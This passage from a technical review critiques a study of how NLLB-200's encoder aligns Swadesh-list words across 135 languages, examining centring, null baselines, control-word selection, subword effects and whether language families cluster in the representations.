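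Mathewson describes the rise in $R$ from 1.15 to 2.46, a factor of 2.14, as the effect of subtracting the language offset. But subtracting a language's mean removes both that language's offset and the global mean that all the vectors share. In the study's own control, subtracting only the global mean from the bare words raised $R$ to 1.76. The global mean therefore accounts for a factor of 1.53 and the language offsets for a factor of 1.40. On a log scale, more than half of the gain comes from correcting for anisotropy, which would be needed even if all 135 languages had the same mean.

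The variance shares predict these numbers fairly well. Subtracting the language means leaves two translations with only their concept part in common, so their average cosine should be close to the concept variance divided by the sum of the concept variance and the remainder. If only the global mean is subtracted, the denominator also includes the variance of the language offsets.

| Bare words | Predicted cosine of translations | Predicted distance | Reported distance |
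|---|---|---|---|
| Global mean subtracted | 44.7 / 100 = 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.574 |
| Language means subtracted | 44.7 / 74.3 = 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.411 |

For words in the frame, the same arithmetic predicts that the language offsets contribute a factor of only about 1.08. Most of the 1.19-fold gain from centring these words would then come from correcting for the global mean.

Part of the similarity between translations could come from spelling. French and Spanish words for a concept often share word fragments, and shared fragments start with identical vectors. Mathewson therefore repeated the bare-word comparison using only pairs of languages with entirely different scripts, such as Latin and Devanagari. Centring then raised the ratio by a factor of 2.27, slightly more than the 2.14 for all pairs. Shared letters evidently don't explain the gain. (Comparisons with loanwords and with other nouns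 address a different question, whether the Swadesh words are special.)

### A null value of 1.01

Mathewson shuffled the concept labels, so that "translations" were random words, to estimate what $R$ would be without any grouping by meaning, and got 1.01 (the abstract gives 0.99). The paper describes the 1.15 for raw bare-word vectors as near this null, and takes it as evidence that raw vectors separate mainly by language. However, the shuffled vectors, unlike the raw ones, had been centred on their language means.

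For centred vectors, the null has to be about 1. The 101 centred vectors $v_c$ of a language sum to zero, so

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_c v_c\Big\|^2 = \sum_c \|v_c\|^2 + \sum_{c\neq c'} v_c\cdot v_{c'}$$

If the vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine between two different words is $-1/100$, so the average distance is 1.01. The concept averages over all languages also sum to zero after centring, so the distance between them is 1.01 too. Shuffling makes the distance between "translations" about 1, so the ratio is 1.01 whatever the encoder has learned. Mathewson's unshuffled figures show the same constraint, since multiplying each centred ratio by its distance between translations gives 2.46 × 0.411 = 1.01 and 1.76 × 0.574 = 1.01. After centring, the numerator of the ratio is fixed, and $R$ only reflects how close translations are.

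This argument doesn't apply to raw vectors, because they don't sum to zero. Their null depends on how the study computes the distance between different concepts. If it compares single words from two languages, the null is 1, because after shuffling, the numerator and denominator of the ratio are averages over the same kind of random pair. In that case 1.15 would be close to the null. If the study first averages each concept over the languages and compares the averages, the null is far lower. With shuffled labels, each average mixes 135 random words and lands near the global mean, so the distance between averages is close to 0.

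The published figures fit only the comparison of averages. Let $V$ be the concept share of the variance, and let $m$ be the squared length of the global mean, in units of the total variance. For vectors of similar length,

$$R_{\text{single words}} \approx \frac{1}{1-V}, \qquad R_{\text{averages}} \approx \frac{V}{V+m}\cdot\frac{1+m}{1-V}$$

In the formula for single words, $m$ cancels, so the bare-word ratio should have been about 1.81 both before and after the global mean was removed. Instead it rose from 1.15 to 1.76. The formula for averages also agrees with a separate result. It gives the frame's raw ratio of 2.25 when $m$ is about 0.82, which implies an average cosine of 0.80 between translations, the value Mathewson reports for the last layer.

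On this reading, the null for raw bare words is about 0.01, and 1.15 is about a hundred times that. I estimated this null from the published shares because Mathewson computed it only on centred vectors. The estimate agrees with the variance table, where concept accounts for more of a bare word's vector than language does. Raw bare words are much less well organised by meaning than framed ones, but 1.15 isn't evidence that they are barely organised by meaning. The centred values of 2.46 and 2.69 can be compared with the centred null of 1.01, and both are well above it.

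### Removing the largest components

Mathewson also tried correcting convergence, the paper's term for the average similarity of a concept's translations, with a method that needs no language labels. The method, usually called "all but the top", subtracts the global mean and then deletes the three principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most.

The method can remove language information if language is the largest source of variation. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025), the first two components separated 1,000 English tokens from 1,000 Japanese tokens, and deleting those components mixed the two languages.

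With 135 languages, three components cannot hold all the language offsets. Mathewson estimated that the variance from the offsets is effectively spread over 13.3 directions, and the variance from the concepts over 38.7. In the frame, the three components hold hardly any of the offsets, because language accounts for only 3.8% of the variance there. Any variance removed beyond that must come from the concepts or the remainder. So this correction is a poor substitute for subtracting language means, especially on framed words.

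Mathewson mainly used the correction to check the ranking of concepts by convergence. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the corrected and uncorrected versions. The correlation stayed above 0.98 when anywhere from zero to ten components were deleted. This supports claims about which concepts converge more than others, but not claims about how strongly the languages converge overall, because a correction could lower every score by the same amount without changing the ranking.

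### Through the layers

On a subset of 39 languages, Mathewson computed convergence at every layer. It rose from 0.35 at layer 0 to 0.86 at layer 10, then fell to 0.80 at layer 11, the last layer. Mathewson attributes the fall to the last layer restoring grammatical detail about verbs and pronouns for the decoder. The mBERT studies that used mean pooling found a similar rise and fall, but with a much earlier peak. A translation encoder might well keep its representations of different languages similar into later layers, since its decoder must be able to use them to write any of 200 languages.

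These are raw cosines between translations, with no comparison curve for unrelated words. Some of the rise from 0.35 to 0.86 could come from growing anisotropy, or from the shared frame mixing further into each word's vector with every layer, and both would also raise the cosines between unrelated words. Two other results suggest that much of the rise is real. The overlap between the nearest neighbours of words in different languages, which doesn't depend on the scale of the cosines, increased 4.35-fold, and the centred distance ratio rose sharply at about layer 6.

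Convergence was lower at the last layer than at layer 10, but Mathewson describes different concepts as still moving apart there, and the centred ratio reached 4.01. The raw curve can therefore be misleading, because the raw similarity of translations can fall while separation by meaning improves, as happened in the vision-language models whose retrieval was almost perfect after centring.

The centred ratio also depends on which languages are sampled. In the same layer, it was 4.01 for the 39 languages and 2.69 for all 135, a larger difference than the one between framed and bare words. The 39 may include a larger share of languages with plenty of training data, which lie closer to the shared concept positions than the rest do.

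### The March and November versions

Mathewson posted the paper in March 2026 and revised it in November. The model and the words stayed the same, but several conclusions changed.

| | March | November |
|---|---|---|
| The frame | Translated into each language | English for every language |
| Convergence, frame against bare word | No significant difference (t = 15.69) | Higher in the frame by 0.129 (t = 15.74) |
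| Main gain from centring | 1.19-fold, in the frame | 2.14-fold for bare words, 1.19-fold in the frame |
| Convergence through the layers | Rises steadily to the last layer | Peaks at layer 10, then falls |

The description of the frame matters most for interpreting the rest. Because the frame was in English, the low language share of 3.8% is partly a result of the design. If the frame had been in each word's own language, its words would have added a language signal, and the same share would have been strong evidence for a shared space. *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator*, the project's website, also described the frame as translated.

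The March version's interpretation of its t-test is wrong. A t value of 15.69 over 101 concepts gives a p-value of about $10^{-28}$, so the difference between the two inputs is almost certainly not due to chance. The March version reported an average absolute difference of 0.128, and the November version reported an average increase of 0.129. The absolute difference would have been clearly larger than the increase if some concepts had risen and others had fallen, so the frame must have raised the score of nearly every concept.

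In March, the evidence that the frame didn't matter was a rank correlation of 0.867 between the two inputs. The November figure is almost the same, 0.866. Both are compatible with a large effect, because a frame that raises every concept's score by a similar amount doesn't change their order. The correlation does show that this order is fairly robust. The variance shares are the relevant comparison for the amount of language-specific structure, and the frame changed them a great deal.

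The project's website predicted that centring would at least double the distance ratio, and the March version acknowledged that its factor of 1.19 fell short. It offered two possible reasons, the small size of the model and the use of a single frame, which might have made the languages artificially alike. The November analysis supports the second explanation. It reaches the predicted doubling, but with bare words, which *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator* had warned could produce degenerate vectors. Changing the headline figure to the one for bare words is defensible, since the frame suppresses the offsets that centring is supposed to remove, and the revision reports both figures. But the prediction was about removing language identity, and the part of the gain that comes from language offsets is 1.40-fold, which is still less than double.

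These results come from one author and one small model. Mathewson didn't run the larger NLLB-200 models, which go up to 54.5 billion parameters, so this work doesn't show whether the language share shrinks or grows with size. The inputs are single words in one frame. The tokeniser splits words more finely in some scripts than in others, which affects the averaged vectors, and Mathewson excluded six languages for this reason after an outlier screen. NLLB-200 was also trained on translations, so its shares can't be applied to mBERT or XLM-R, for which no one has yet published the same partition with and without a frame.

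## Which words to compare with: loanwords, matched nouns and unrelated word pairs

Mathewson also asked whether NLLB-200's encoder aligns basic vocabulary across languages more tightly than other vocabulary. The answer changed with each set of comparison words.

### Basic words against three sets of rivals

Swadesh compiled his lists in the 1950s to estimate how long ago related languages had split, by counting how many words in two languages still descend from a common ancestor. He chose the meanings largely by intuition and cut an early list of about 200 to 100.

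Mathewson hypothesizes that the encoder represents meanings with a stable history most uniformly. The measure is again the convergence of a concept's translations, with each word in the English frame. One result in the March version of the paper already fits the hypothesis badly. "Louse" had the lowest convergence of all the concepts, although linguists who ranked Swadesh's 100 words by stability put it first.

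| Basic words | Compared with | Convergence, basic words | Convergence, other words | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 60 modern words, such as "radio" and "hotel" | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.000 |
| Whole list | 60 matched concrete nouns | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.087 |
| Nouns only | 60 matched concrete nouns | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.004 |

The p-value is 1.000 despite the large gap because the test was one-sided. It tested only whether basic words scored higher than modern words, and they scored clearly lower. A randomly chosen basic word outscored a randomly chosen modern word only 25% of the time. Basic words outscored matched nouns 56% of the time, with a one-sided p-value of 0.087. A two-sided test would have given about 0.17.

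The comparison unfairly favors the modern words because many languages borrowed them. Their spelling overlap across languages averages 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.13 for the Swadesh words. Words with the same spelling share tokens, so their vectors start out alike.

Experiments on false friends, words with the same spelling but different meanings, show that identical spelling can raise similarity without any shared meaning. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained small Dutch-English models and varied which identically spelled words shared a starting vector across the two languages. Sharing a vector made a word's representations in Dutch and English sentences more alike, even for words such as "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) reports a stronger effect for English paired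 with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili. In models where the two languages shared only tokens with dissimilar meanings, those tokens ended up closer together than tokens with similar meanings. The confusion also affects behaviour. Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, found that generative models often did worse than random guessing on false friends such as "gift", which means "poison" in German.

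Mathewson also finds that spelling overlap explains only 1.2% of the variance in convergence within the Swadesh list, when a random variable would explain about 1% across 101 concepts. But the Swadesh words overlap little in spelling, so this is weak evidence about how much spelling affects convergence for a word like "hotel".

The second set fixes the spelling problem because its 60 nouns are not loanwords, and their spelling overlap is 0.12. But the parts of speech no longer match, since the Swadesh list also contains verbs, adjectives and pronouns. Semantic category explains 25.4% of the variance in convergence within the list, compared with about 7% for eight random groups, and pronouns converge least. The comparison is therefore partly between grammatical words and concrete ones, and concrete words also fit the frame better. The third comparison removes this mismatch, and basic words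 then converge more than the words they are compared with.

The translations may still bias the comparison towards the Swadesh words. In the March version, Mathewson says that a language model translated the comparison words and no native speakers checked them. A wrong translation lowers a word's convergence, so errors would make the comparison words look less aligned than they are. Picture-naming studies, in which speakers name what they see, could supply more reliable words. They also offer plenty of nouns from outside the basic list. *Everybody Likes to Sleep* (2025), which compares such data from 30 languages, found only 37 of Swadesh's basic nouns in a set of 1,286 items.

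### Choosing the comparison after seeing the result

The March version contained only the first two comparisons, and Mathewson added the nouns-only test in November. A p-value of 0.004 means that, if basic and other nouns converged equally, a test chosen in advance would show a gap at least this large by chance 4 times in 1,000. The chance is higher if a researcher keeps changing the comparison until basic words show more convergence, and nobody can calculate it without knowing which other comparisons the researcher would have tried.

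As a rough correction, if the p-value of 0.004 is one-sided like the other two, the two-sided value is about 0.008, and multiplying by three for the three comparisons gives 0.024. The result is still significant at the 0.05 level, but by a much smaller margin.

The number of tests matters less here than what Mathewson already knew. In the March version, the whole list scored 0.02 higher than the matched nouns, and pronouns scored lowest. It was predictable that dropping the pronouns would widen the gap. But the reason for dropping them doesn't depend on the result, since a careful reviewer would have asked for nouns on both sides before seeing any scores. The nouns-only comparison is therefore the best of the three, but it is weaker evidence than the same comparison would be on new words or another model.

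Results about categories within the list are also fragile. In NLLB-200, words for nature converge well. With the largest components removed, they average 0.72, compared with 0.45 for pronouns. Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, found nearly the opposite in mBERT and XLM-R. Using 196 Swadesh concepts in 81 languages, they tested whether the words of a category stand in the same relations to each other in every language, by ranking the distances between the words within each language and correlating the rankings across languages. Their score is one minus that correlation, so 1 means no agreement. In mBERT, nature and motion words scored 0.924, the worst of four categories, and words for properties, time, actions and objects scored 0.874, the best.

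The studies differ in their models, categories and inputs, but the measures could disagree even if those were the same. For example, if all the nature words lie close together, a small error in each vector barely changes the similarity of translations but can scramble the order of the distances between words. Wang and colleagues state that they preregistered nothing, but they repeated the analysis with another grouping, which moved 22 concepts. Nature and motion words still did worse than the properties-and-objects group, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of groups.

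### Subword count

NLLB-200's tokeniser still splits the matched nouns into more pieces than the Swadesh nouns, 2.21 on average against 1.73. When Mathewson regressed convergence on both the number of pieces and Swadesh-list membership, the number of pieces was a significant predictor (p = 7 × 10⁻⁷) and list membership no longer was (p = 0.510).

Mathewson concludes that basic words converge better because they have fewer pieces. This is plausible, since frequent words tend to be short and tokenisers tend to give frequent strings their own tokens. But the regression would look the same if frequency caused both the lower piece count and the better convergence. The comparison nouns were supposed to match the Swadesh nouns in frequency, yet they have more pieces, so the match may not hold in all 135 languages.

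Other evidence on whether splitting a word harms its representation is mixed:

- Languages that XLM-R's tokeniser splits more finely do worse on tests of sentence vectors. In *ALEE* (2026), the correlation was between −0.52 and −0.79 on three datasets. The same paper notes that a high count can also reflect complex word forms or the script.
- *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) found that more pieces don't necessarily make a word's representation worse. Pairs of split words also tended to get higher similarity scores than pairs containing an unsplit word, which would favour the comparison nouns.
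- *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) tested the cause directly by training bilingual models with different tokenisers of 64,000 tokens each. Some tokenisers covered 5 languages and others 419, which left each language a smaller share of the vocabulary. Alignment generally rose with a language's share, but mainly in the early and middle layers, and looking only at the output layer could miss the effect.

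The last experiment shows that the tokeniser can change alignment, but not that piece count explains Mathewson's result, which comes from the last layer of a translation encoder.

Even if mediation is right, basic nouns still converge more than other nouns. The regression found no evidence that they converge more than equally compact nouns, and this second comparison matters to someone who wants to attribute the convergence to the meanings themselves. The p-value of 0.510 means only that the regression did not detect a difference, so it can't rule out a small remaining advantage.

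### Differences between words

The same problem arises when a study compares pairs of words. Mathewson tested whether the step from "man" to "woman" is the same in every language, which would suggest that the encoder has a common way of representing the relation. In the additive model, the step in language $\ell$ from concept $a$ to concept $b$ is

$$d_\ell(a,b) = e_{b,\ell} - e_{a,\ell} = (\mu_b - \mu_a) + (\varepsilon_{b,\ell} - \varepsilon_{a,\ell})$$

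The global mean $\bar e$ and the language offset $\lambda_\ell$ are in both vectors, so subtracting one vector from the other cancels them. In the toy example, the step from "water" to "stone" is (−1, 1, 0) in both languages whatever the offsets, so it is perfectly consistent even though the two words aren't related in any interesting way.

Mathewson's consistency score is the cosine between each language's step and the average step, averaged over the languages. The remainders of a concept sum to zero across languages, so the average step is exactly $\mu_b - \mu_a$. Let $D$ be its length and $\sigma$ the typical length of the remainder term. If the remainder term is roughly at right angles to the average step,

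$$\text{consistency} \approx \frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 6$, two concepts 6 apart score 0.71 and two concepts 12 apart score 0.89. The formula doesn't depend on whether the concepts are related. Unrelated words are often further apart than related ones, so they can score higher.

Consistency averaged 0.82 for fifteen related pairs and 0.86 for seven unrelated pairs, such as "stone" and "sleep". Across the 22 pairs, the correlation between consistency and distance was 0.84. The March version had reported an average consistency of 0.84 over 22 pairs, apparently the same ones, and taken it as evidence of a shared geometry of relations without using unrelated pairs as a comparison.

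The same problem had come up earlier with word vectors for a single language. The usual test was the analogy, which subtracts the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris", adds the difference to the vector for "China", and checks whether the nearest word is "Beijing". *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) compared this method with simpler baselines. In one set of vectors, the analogy method was right for 60% of problems, while taking the nearest neighbour of the third word ("China" in this example) was right for 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and even subtracting the difference instead of adding it was right 45% of the time.

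Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured how parallel the vector offsets between paired words are within a relation. They compared real word pairs with mismatched ones, using English word2vec vectors.

| Word pairs | Word forms ("cat", "cats") | World knowledge (country, capital) | Word meanings (synonyms, antonyms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 0.295 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
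| Same words, partners shuffled | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Partners from another relation of the same type | 0.147 | 0.260 | 0.093 |

For world knowledge, the steps between mismatched pairs were more parallel than those between real pairs. If all the countries lie in one region and all the capitals in another, every step from a country to a capital points in a similar direction, including the step from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues therefore recommend scoring real pairs by how far they stand out from shuffled ones. On that score, where 0.5 is chance, word forms reached 0.85 and world knowledge only 0.56.

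### Three corrections for distance

One of Mathewson's three corrections fits a line that predicts consistency from distance and keeps the residuals, the differences between the measured and predicted values. Related pairs were 0.012 above the line on average and unrelated pairs 0.025 below it (p = 0.003). Residuals from a fitted line always sum to zero, so these two averages amount to a single finding. A straight line is a poor fit for a curve that flattens as it approaches 1, and this alone can put the most distant pairs below the line. Mathewson also reports using a curved fit.

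Another correction is to use better controls. Mathewson matched the 15 related pairs with 15 unrelated pairs of the same parts of speech and similar distance (10.18 for related pairs, 10.74 for controls). The related pairs then scored higher than the controls, 0.82 against 0.78, reversing the original order. The reported p-value of 0.045 is again one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.09. After adjustment for the remaining difference in distance, the evidence was much stronger (p = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵).

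The third correction drops the steps and uses the cosine between the two words' remainders. In the frame, this cosine averaged +0.17 for related pairs and 0.00 for unrelated pairs. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair and every matched control.

This measure is the cleanest of the three because it doesn't depend on the distance between the concepts and its baseline is known. A language's remainders sum to zero, like its centred vectors, so the cosine between the remainders of two arbitrary words should average about −0.01. When remainders point the same way, part of them cancels in the subtraction, which lowers the $\sigma^2$ used in the consistency score. A cosine of 0.17 cuts $\sigma^2$ by about 17%, which would raise a score of 0.78 to 0.81 if the distance between the concepts stayed the same. The related pairs were slightly closer together than their controls, so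 this effect probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Shared spelling could still produce some of the coupling. The Chinese words for "man" and "woman" both contain the character for "person", so anything unusual about how the encoder handles that character would affect both. Matching on part of speech and distance doesn't remove this effect. A broader check would take all 5,050 possible pairs of the 101 concepts and compare each related pair with every unrelated pair that has a similar distance and similar spelling overlap. This would also avoid choosing controls by hand.

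### Building a control set

A control set should match the words of interest on every variable that can change the score but isn't part of the claim. Single words should match at least on part of speech, spelling overlap across languages, number of meanings and source of translations. Pairs should also match on distance. The number of meanings matters because translations of ambiguous English words such as "bark" and "lie" may scatter even when the encoder handles each sense well. Researchers should choose the variables before they see any scores.

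It is harder to decide whether to match on variables such as subword count and frequency, because they may be part of the reason that basic words are well aligned. Matching on them can hide a real effect, but not matching on them can make an effect of word length look like an effect of meaning. It is better to report both results, as Mathewson does, and to explain what each one shows.

A control set can match perfectly in English and still be badly unbalanced in the other languages, and this is easy to miss. In the Dutch-English study, the controls for cognates had the same length and English frequency as the cognates. But the models were trained on three times as much Dutch as English, and when a cognate had one vector for both languages, that vector was also trained on all the word's Dutch occurrences. The models predicted both cognates and false friends more easily than their controls,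 and Škrjanec and colleagues traced the advantage mainly to frequency. Researchers therefore need to check the balance in every language the model was trained on.

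## Do languages group by family inside the encoder?

Spanish and Italian both descend from Latin and still share much of their vocabulary and grammar. If an encoder picks up such similarities, its representations of related languages should be closer together than those of unrelated ones, even though nobody tells the model which languages are related. Several studies report this, but some subtract each language's mean representation before comparing languages, while others compare the means themselves.

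### Clusters in a translation model

In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) studied a Google translation model with 375 million parameters. It was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs between English and 102 other languages, with about 10,000 pairs for the languages with the least data and a billion for those with the most. They took nearly 3,000 test sentences that exist in all 103 languages, mean-pooled each sentence, and computed SVCCA for every pair of languages. They then plotted the results on a two-dimensional map in which similar languages lie close together.

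With English as the target, the source languages formed partly overlapping groups at the top of the encoder, including Slavic, Germanic, Romance, Indo-Aryan and Dravidian ones. The Slavic group also split into its known branches. Relatives with different scripts are the most informative cases. Serbian (Cyrillic in this dataset) and Croatian (Latin) share no word pieces, yet each was the other's nearest neighbour even in the embedding layer, before the encoder had mixed in any context. The four Dravidian languages, each with its own script, also grouped together.

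Script mattered more at the bottom of the encoder than at the top, as the nearest neighbours of individual languages show.

| Language | Three nearest, embedding layer | Three nearest, top of encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Catalan, Galician, Portuguese | Catalan, Portuguese, Galician |
| Urdu | Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto | Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali |
| Yiddish | Lao, German, Thai | German, Norwegian, Danish |
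| Basque | Indonesian, Javanese, Portuguese | Portuguese, Spanish, Galician |

Basque has no known living relatives, so common descent can't explain its neighbours at the top of the encoder. Borrowing from the surrounding languages is a likelier reason. Sinhala is an Indo-Aryan language, but it sat among the Dravidian languages there, with Tamil as its nearest neighbour. Sinhala and Tamil have shared Sri Lanka for more than a thousand years. Kudugunta and colleagues point out that web pages in the two languages may also cover the same local topics. They warn that such factors make a rigorous comparison with language families very difficult.

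The representations also depend on the target language, which a marker at the start of each source sentence names. When the researchers compared the same English sentences under different markers, the encodings grew less alike from layer to layer. A version that compared single tokens didn't show this at the top layer, which they suspect is an artefact of that method. The token version also showed some grouping of the English encodings by the family of the target language, which must come from the markers because the English text was the same every time. Markers can't explain the family groups on the main map, because every sentence on it had the marker for English. The model also received no label for the source language, so those groups must come from the text.

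In another experiment, which doesn't rely on a map, the researchers continued training the model on one language pair at a time and measured how far every language's encodings moved. Training on Turkish or Kyrgyz moved the other Turkic languages relatively little, and training on Spanish or Catalan moved the other Romance languages relatively little. Languages with a lot of data, such as Chinese and German, hardly moved whatever the training pair was, so the amount of data matters as well as the family.

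### Clusters in the offsets and clusters that survive centring

SVCCA subtracts each language's mean, so constant differences between languages can't produce the groups that Kudugunta and colleagues found. Libovický and colleagues did the opposite and clustered the means. They joined the closest means by cosine distance until the number of clusters equalled the number of language families, and left out families with fewer than three languages in mBERT. The last step is sensible, because a family with one member can't form a group. (*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) also reports family groups in mBERT, but several of its families, such as those of Japanese and Korean, have one language each.)

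Libovický and colleagues scored the clusters with the V-measure, which combines how consistently each cluster contains only one family with how consistently each family stays in one cluster. The random baseline was high (62.1 out of 100), probably because small clusters often contain only one family by chance, and a cluster of one language always does. mBERT's clusters cover 54% of the distance from this baseline to a perfect score, and XLM-R's cover 19%. The researchers suspect that mBERT scores higher because of its sentence-adjacency task, since two sentences in different languages are never adjacent.

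Languages can form entirely different clusters by their means than they do after centring. For example, four languages, A to D, might represent the toy words "water" and "stone" with the meaning in the first two coordinates and a language offset in the third. The offset is 3 in A and B and −3 in C and D. The fourth coordinate depends on both word and language. It is 0.5 for "water" and −0.5 for "stone" in A and C, and the reverse in B and D. This coordinate averages to zero in every language, so the means group A with B and C with D, while the centred vectors group A with C and B with D.

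| Languages | Distance between translations, raw | Distance between language means | Distance between translations, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, C and D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C, B and D | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A and D, B and C | 6.08 | 6 | 1 |

The raw distances and the means group A with B and C with D, but after centring, A groups with C and B with D. If A and B share a script while A and C share an ancestor, a study using the raw distances or the means would report that the encoder groups languages by script, and a study that centred first would report that it groups them by family, though each would be right about what it measured.

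### Why a tree or a map always shows groups

A dendrogram is the tree that hierarchical clustering produces. The algorithm starts with each language on its own and repeatedly joins the two closest languages or groups until they are all in one tree. The algorithm produces branches for any input, including random numbers.

Suppose four languages lie almost evenly spaced on a line, at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.1. The algorithm joins the first two and the last two, each at a distance of 1. If it uses the average distance between members of different groups, it then joins the two pairs at 2.1. The tree shows two tight families separated by about twice the distance within each, although the gap between them is only a tenth wider than the gaps inside them. A real example is the tree in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), where Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese form one branch.

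Two-dimensional maps have a related problem because they compress hundreds of dimensions into two, which must distort some distances. The popular method t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together and does little to preserve the distances between groups, so the size of a gap on the map means little. Colouring the points by family makes it easy to notice the groups that match a family and overlook those that don't.

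*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) shows how hard such groups are to interpret. Stap fine-tuned a generative translation model with 7 billion parameters on different numbers of languages, reduced its layer-12 vectors with t-SNE, and clustered the results. Stap chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. The score requires at least two clusters, so this method cannot show that there is only one.

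The translations formed three clusters by target language: one for Icelandic, one for Japanese, and one for Czech, Polish, Swedish and Ukrainian. As the fine-tuning covered more languages, the average distance inside the last cluster fell step by step from 0.55 to 0.47, while it rose in the other two. Stap takes this as a sign that related languages overlap more. But Swedish is a Germanic language, like Icelandic, and the other three in its cluster are Slavic. The clusters don't match the language families, so something other than descent must have helped to form them.

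### Which properties predict similarity

Stap, Niculae and Monz (2023), in *Viewing Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Machine Translation Through a Representational Lens*, compared family with other explanations for why languages have similar representations. They trained a translation model on transcripts of TED talks and gave it the same sentences in 52 languages to translate into English. For each of the 1,326 pairs of languages, they measured the cosine similarity of the vectors that the decoder receives from the encoder at each step of the translation. They then tried to predict these similarities from properties of the languages and the training data, each time testing on a language that the predictor was not trained on. The table gives the average error of their best predictor.

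| Information given to the predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.061 |
| Overlap in word pieces | 0.031 |
| Share of training sentences with the same English translation | 0.034 |
| Difference in how much of the vocabulary each language uses | 0.035 |
| Difference in amount of training data | 0.046 |
| Distance in the family tree | 0.049 |
| Geographic distance | 0.049 |
| All properties of the data | 0.021 |
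| All linguistic properties | 0.034 |
| Everything | 0.016 |

Distance in the family tree predicts similarity better than random numbers but worse than any of the data properties. Family may still have an effect, since related languages share word pieces partly because they are related. Adding the linguistic properties to the data properties also lowered the error from 0.021 to 0.016. But in a study that tests only family, much of the apparent effect of family would come from overlapping vocabulary and training data. The vectors also depend on the decoder, so the result may not hold for the encoder alone.

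### Testing NLLB-200 against phonetic distance

A numerical test needs a measure of how related two languages are. Mathewson used phonetic distance, which is the number of sounds one must insert, delete or replace to turn a word into its translation, divided by the length of the longer word and averaged over 40 basic words. The encoder distance between two languages is the average cosine distance between their word vectors for the 101 Swadesh concepts. Mathewson used raw vectors, so this distance includes the language offsets. According to *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026), Rama and colleagues took a related approach with mBERT in 2020 and found that clusters based on similar word lists matched the expert classification well.

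The 88 languages with data on both sides give 3,828 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. Each language appears in 87 of them, and if the tokeniser handles it badly, all 87 distances shift together. An ordinary significance test assumes independence, so its p-values are far too small.

The Mantel test allows for such dependence, as *Multi-SimLex* (2020) explains. It works as follows:

1. Arrange each set of distances as a square table, with the languages as both rows and columns, and compute the correlation between the two tables.
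2. Shuffle the language names in one table, moving each row together with its column, so that Zulu's distances might end up under "French".
3. Compute the correlation again, and repeat this many times.

The p-value is the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the real data, usually with the real data counted as one of them:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles with } r \ge r_{\text{real}}\}}{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles}\}}$$

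With 999 shuffles it can't go below 0.001. Mathewson's results, as rank correlations, were:

| Language pairs | Number | In the English frame | Bare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,828 | 0.13 (p = 0.020) | 0.24 (p = 0.001) |
| Same subfamily | 321 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Same subfamily, different scripts | 53 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Different branches of Indo-European | 374 | 0.10 | |
| Unrelated families | 3,133 | 0.04 | |

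Unrelated languages make up 81.8% of the pairs, and nearly all of their phonetic distances are between 0.90 and 1.00. That leaves hardly any variation for the encoder's distances to follow, so the 0.04 is weak evidence about the encoder.

This also makes 0.24 look weaker than it is. Suppose that same-subfamily pairs were closer than all other pairs on both measures, and that the order was otherwise random. If the groups of pairs make up fractions $f_k$ of the total, the expected rank correlation is

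$$1 - \sum_k f_k^3$$

With fractions of 0.084 and 0.916 this is 0.23. So even an encoder that separated subfamilies perfectly could score about 0.23 here. NLLB-200 scores 0.24 on the bare words. Other patterns can give the same number, so this doesn't prove that NLLB-200 separates subfamilies perfectly, but 0 and 1 are the wrong reference points for judging the score.

The 0.65 may partly reflect differences between subfamilies, because the 321 pairs come from six of them: Romance, Germanic, Slavic, Indo-Iranian, Bantu and Turkic. By the same formula, if two equally large subfamilies didn't overlap on either measure, and one had larger distances on both, their pooled correlation would be 0.75 even with no relation inside either of them. Mathewson's significance test correctly accounts for this by shuffling names only within each subfamily, which keeps any difference between subfamilies in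 the shuffled data. None of the 9,999 shuffles gave a correlation as high as the real one (p = 0.0001), so the encoder's distances do follow phonetic distance inside subfamilies. But the paper doesn't report the average correlation across the shuffles, which would show how much differences between subfamilies contribute to the 0.65.

### Where the family signal sits

The frame lowered the correlation over all pairs from 0.24 to 0.13 but raised it within subfamilies from 0.57 to 0.65. This may be because language offsets account for less of the distance between translations in the frame. Two translations have the same concept part, so they differ only in their language offsets and remainders. For bare words, the offsets make up 25.7% of the variance and the remainders 29.6%, so the offsets account for about 46% of the average squared distance between translations. In the frame, they account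 for about 11%.

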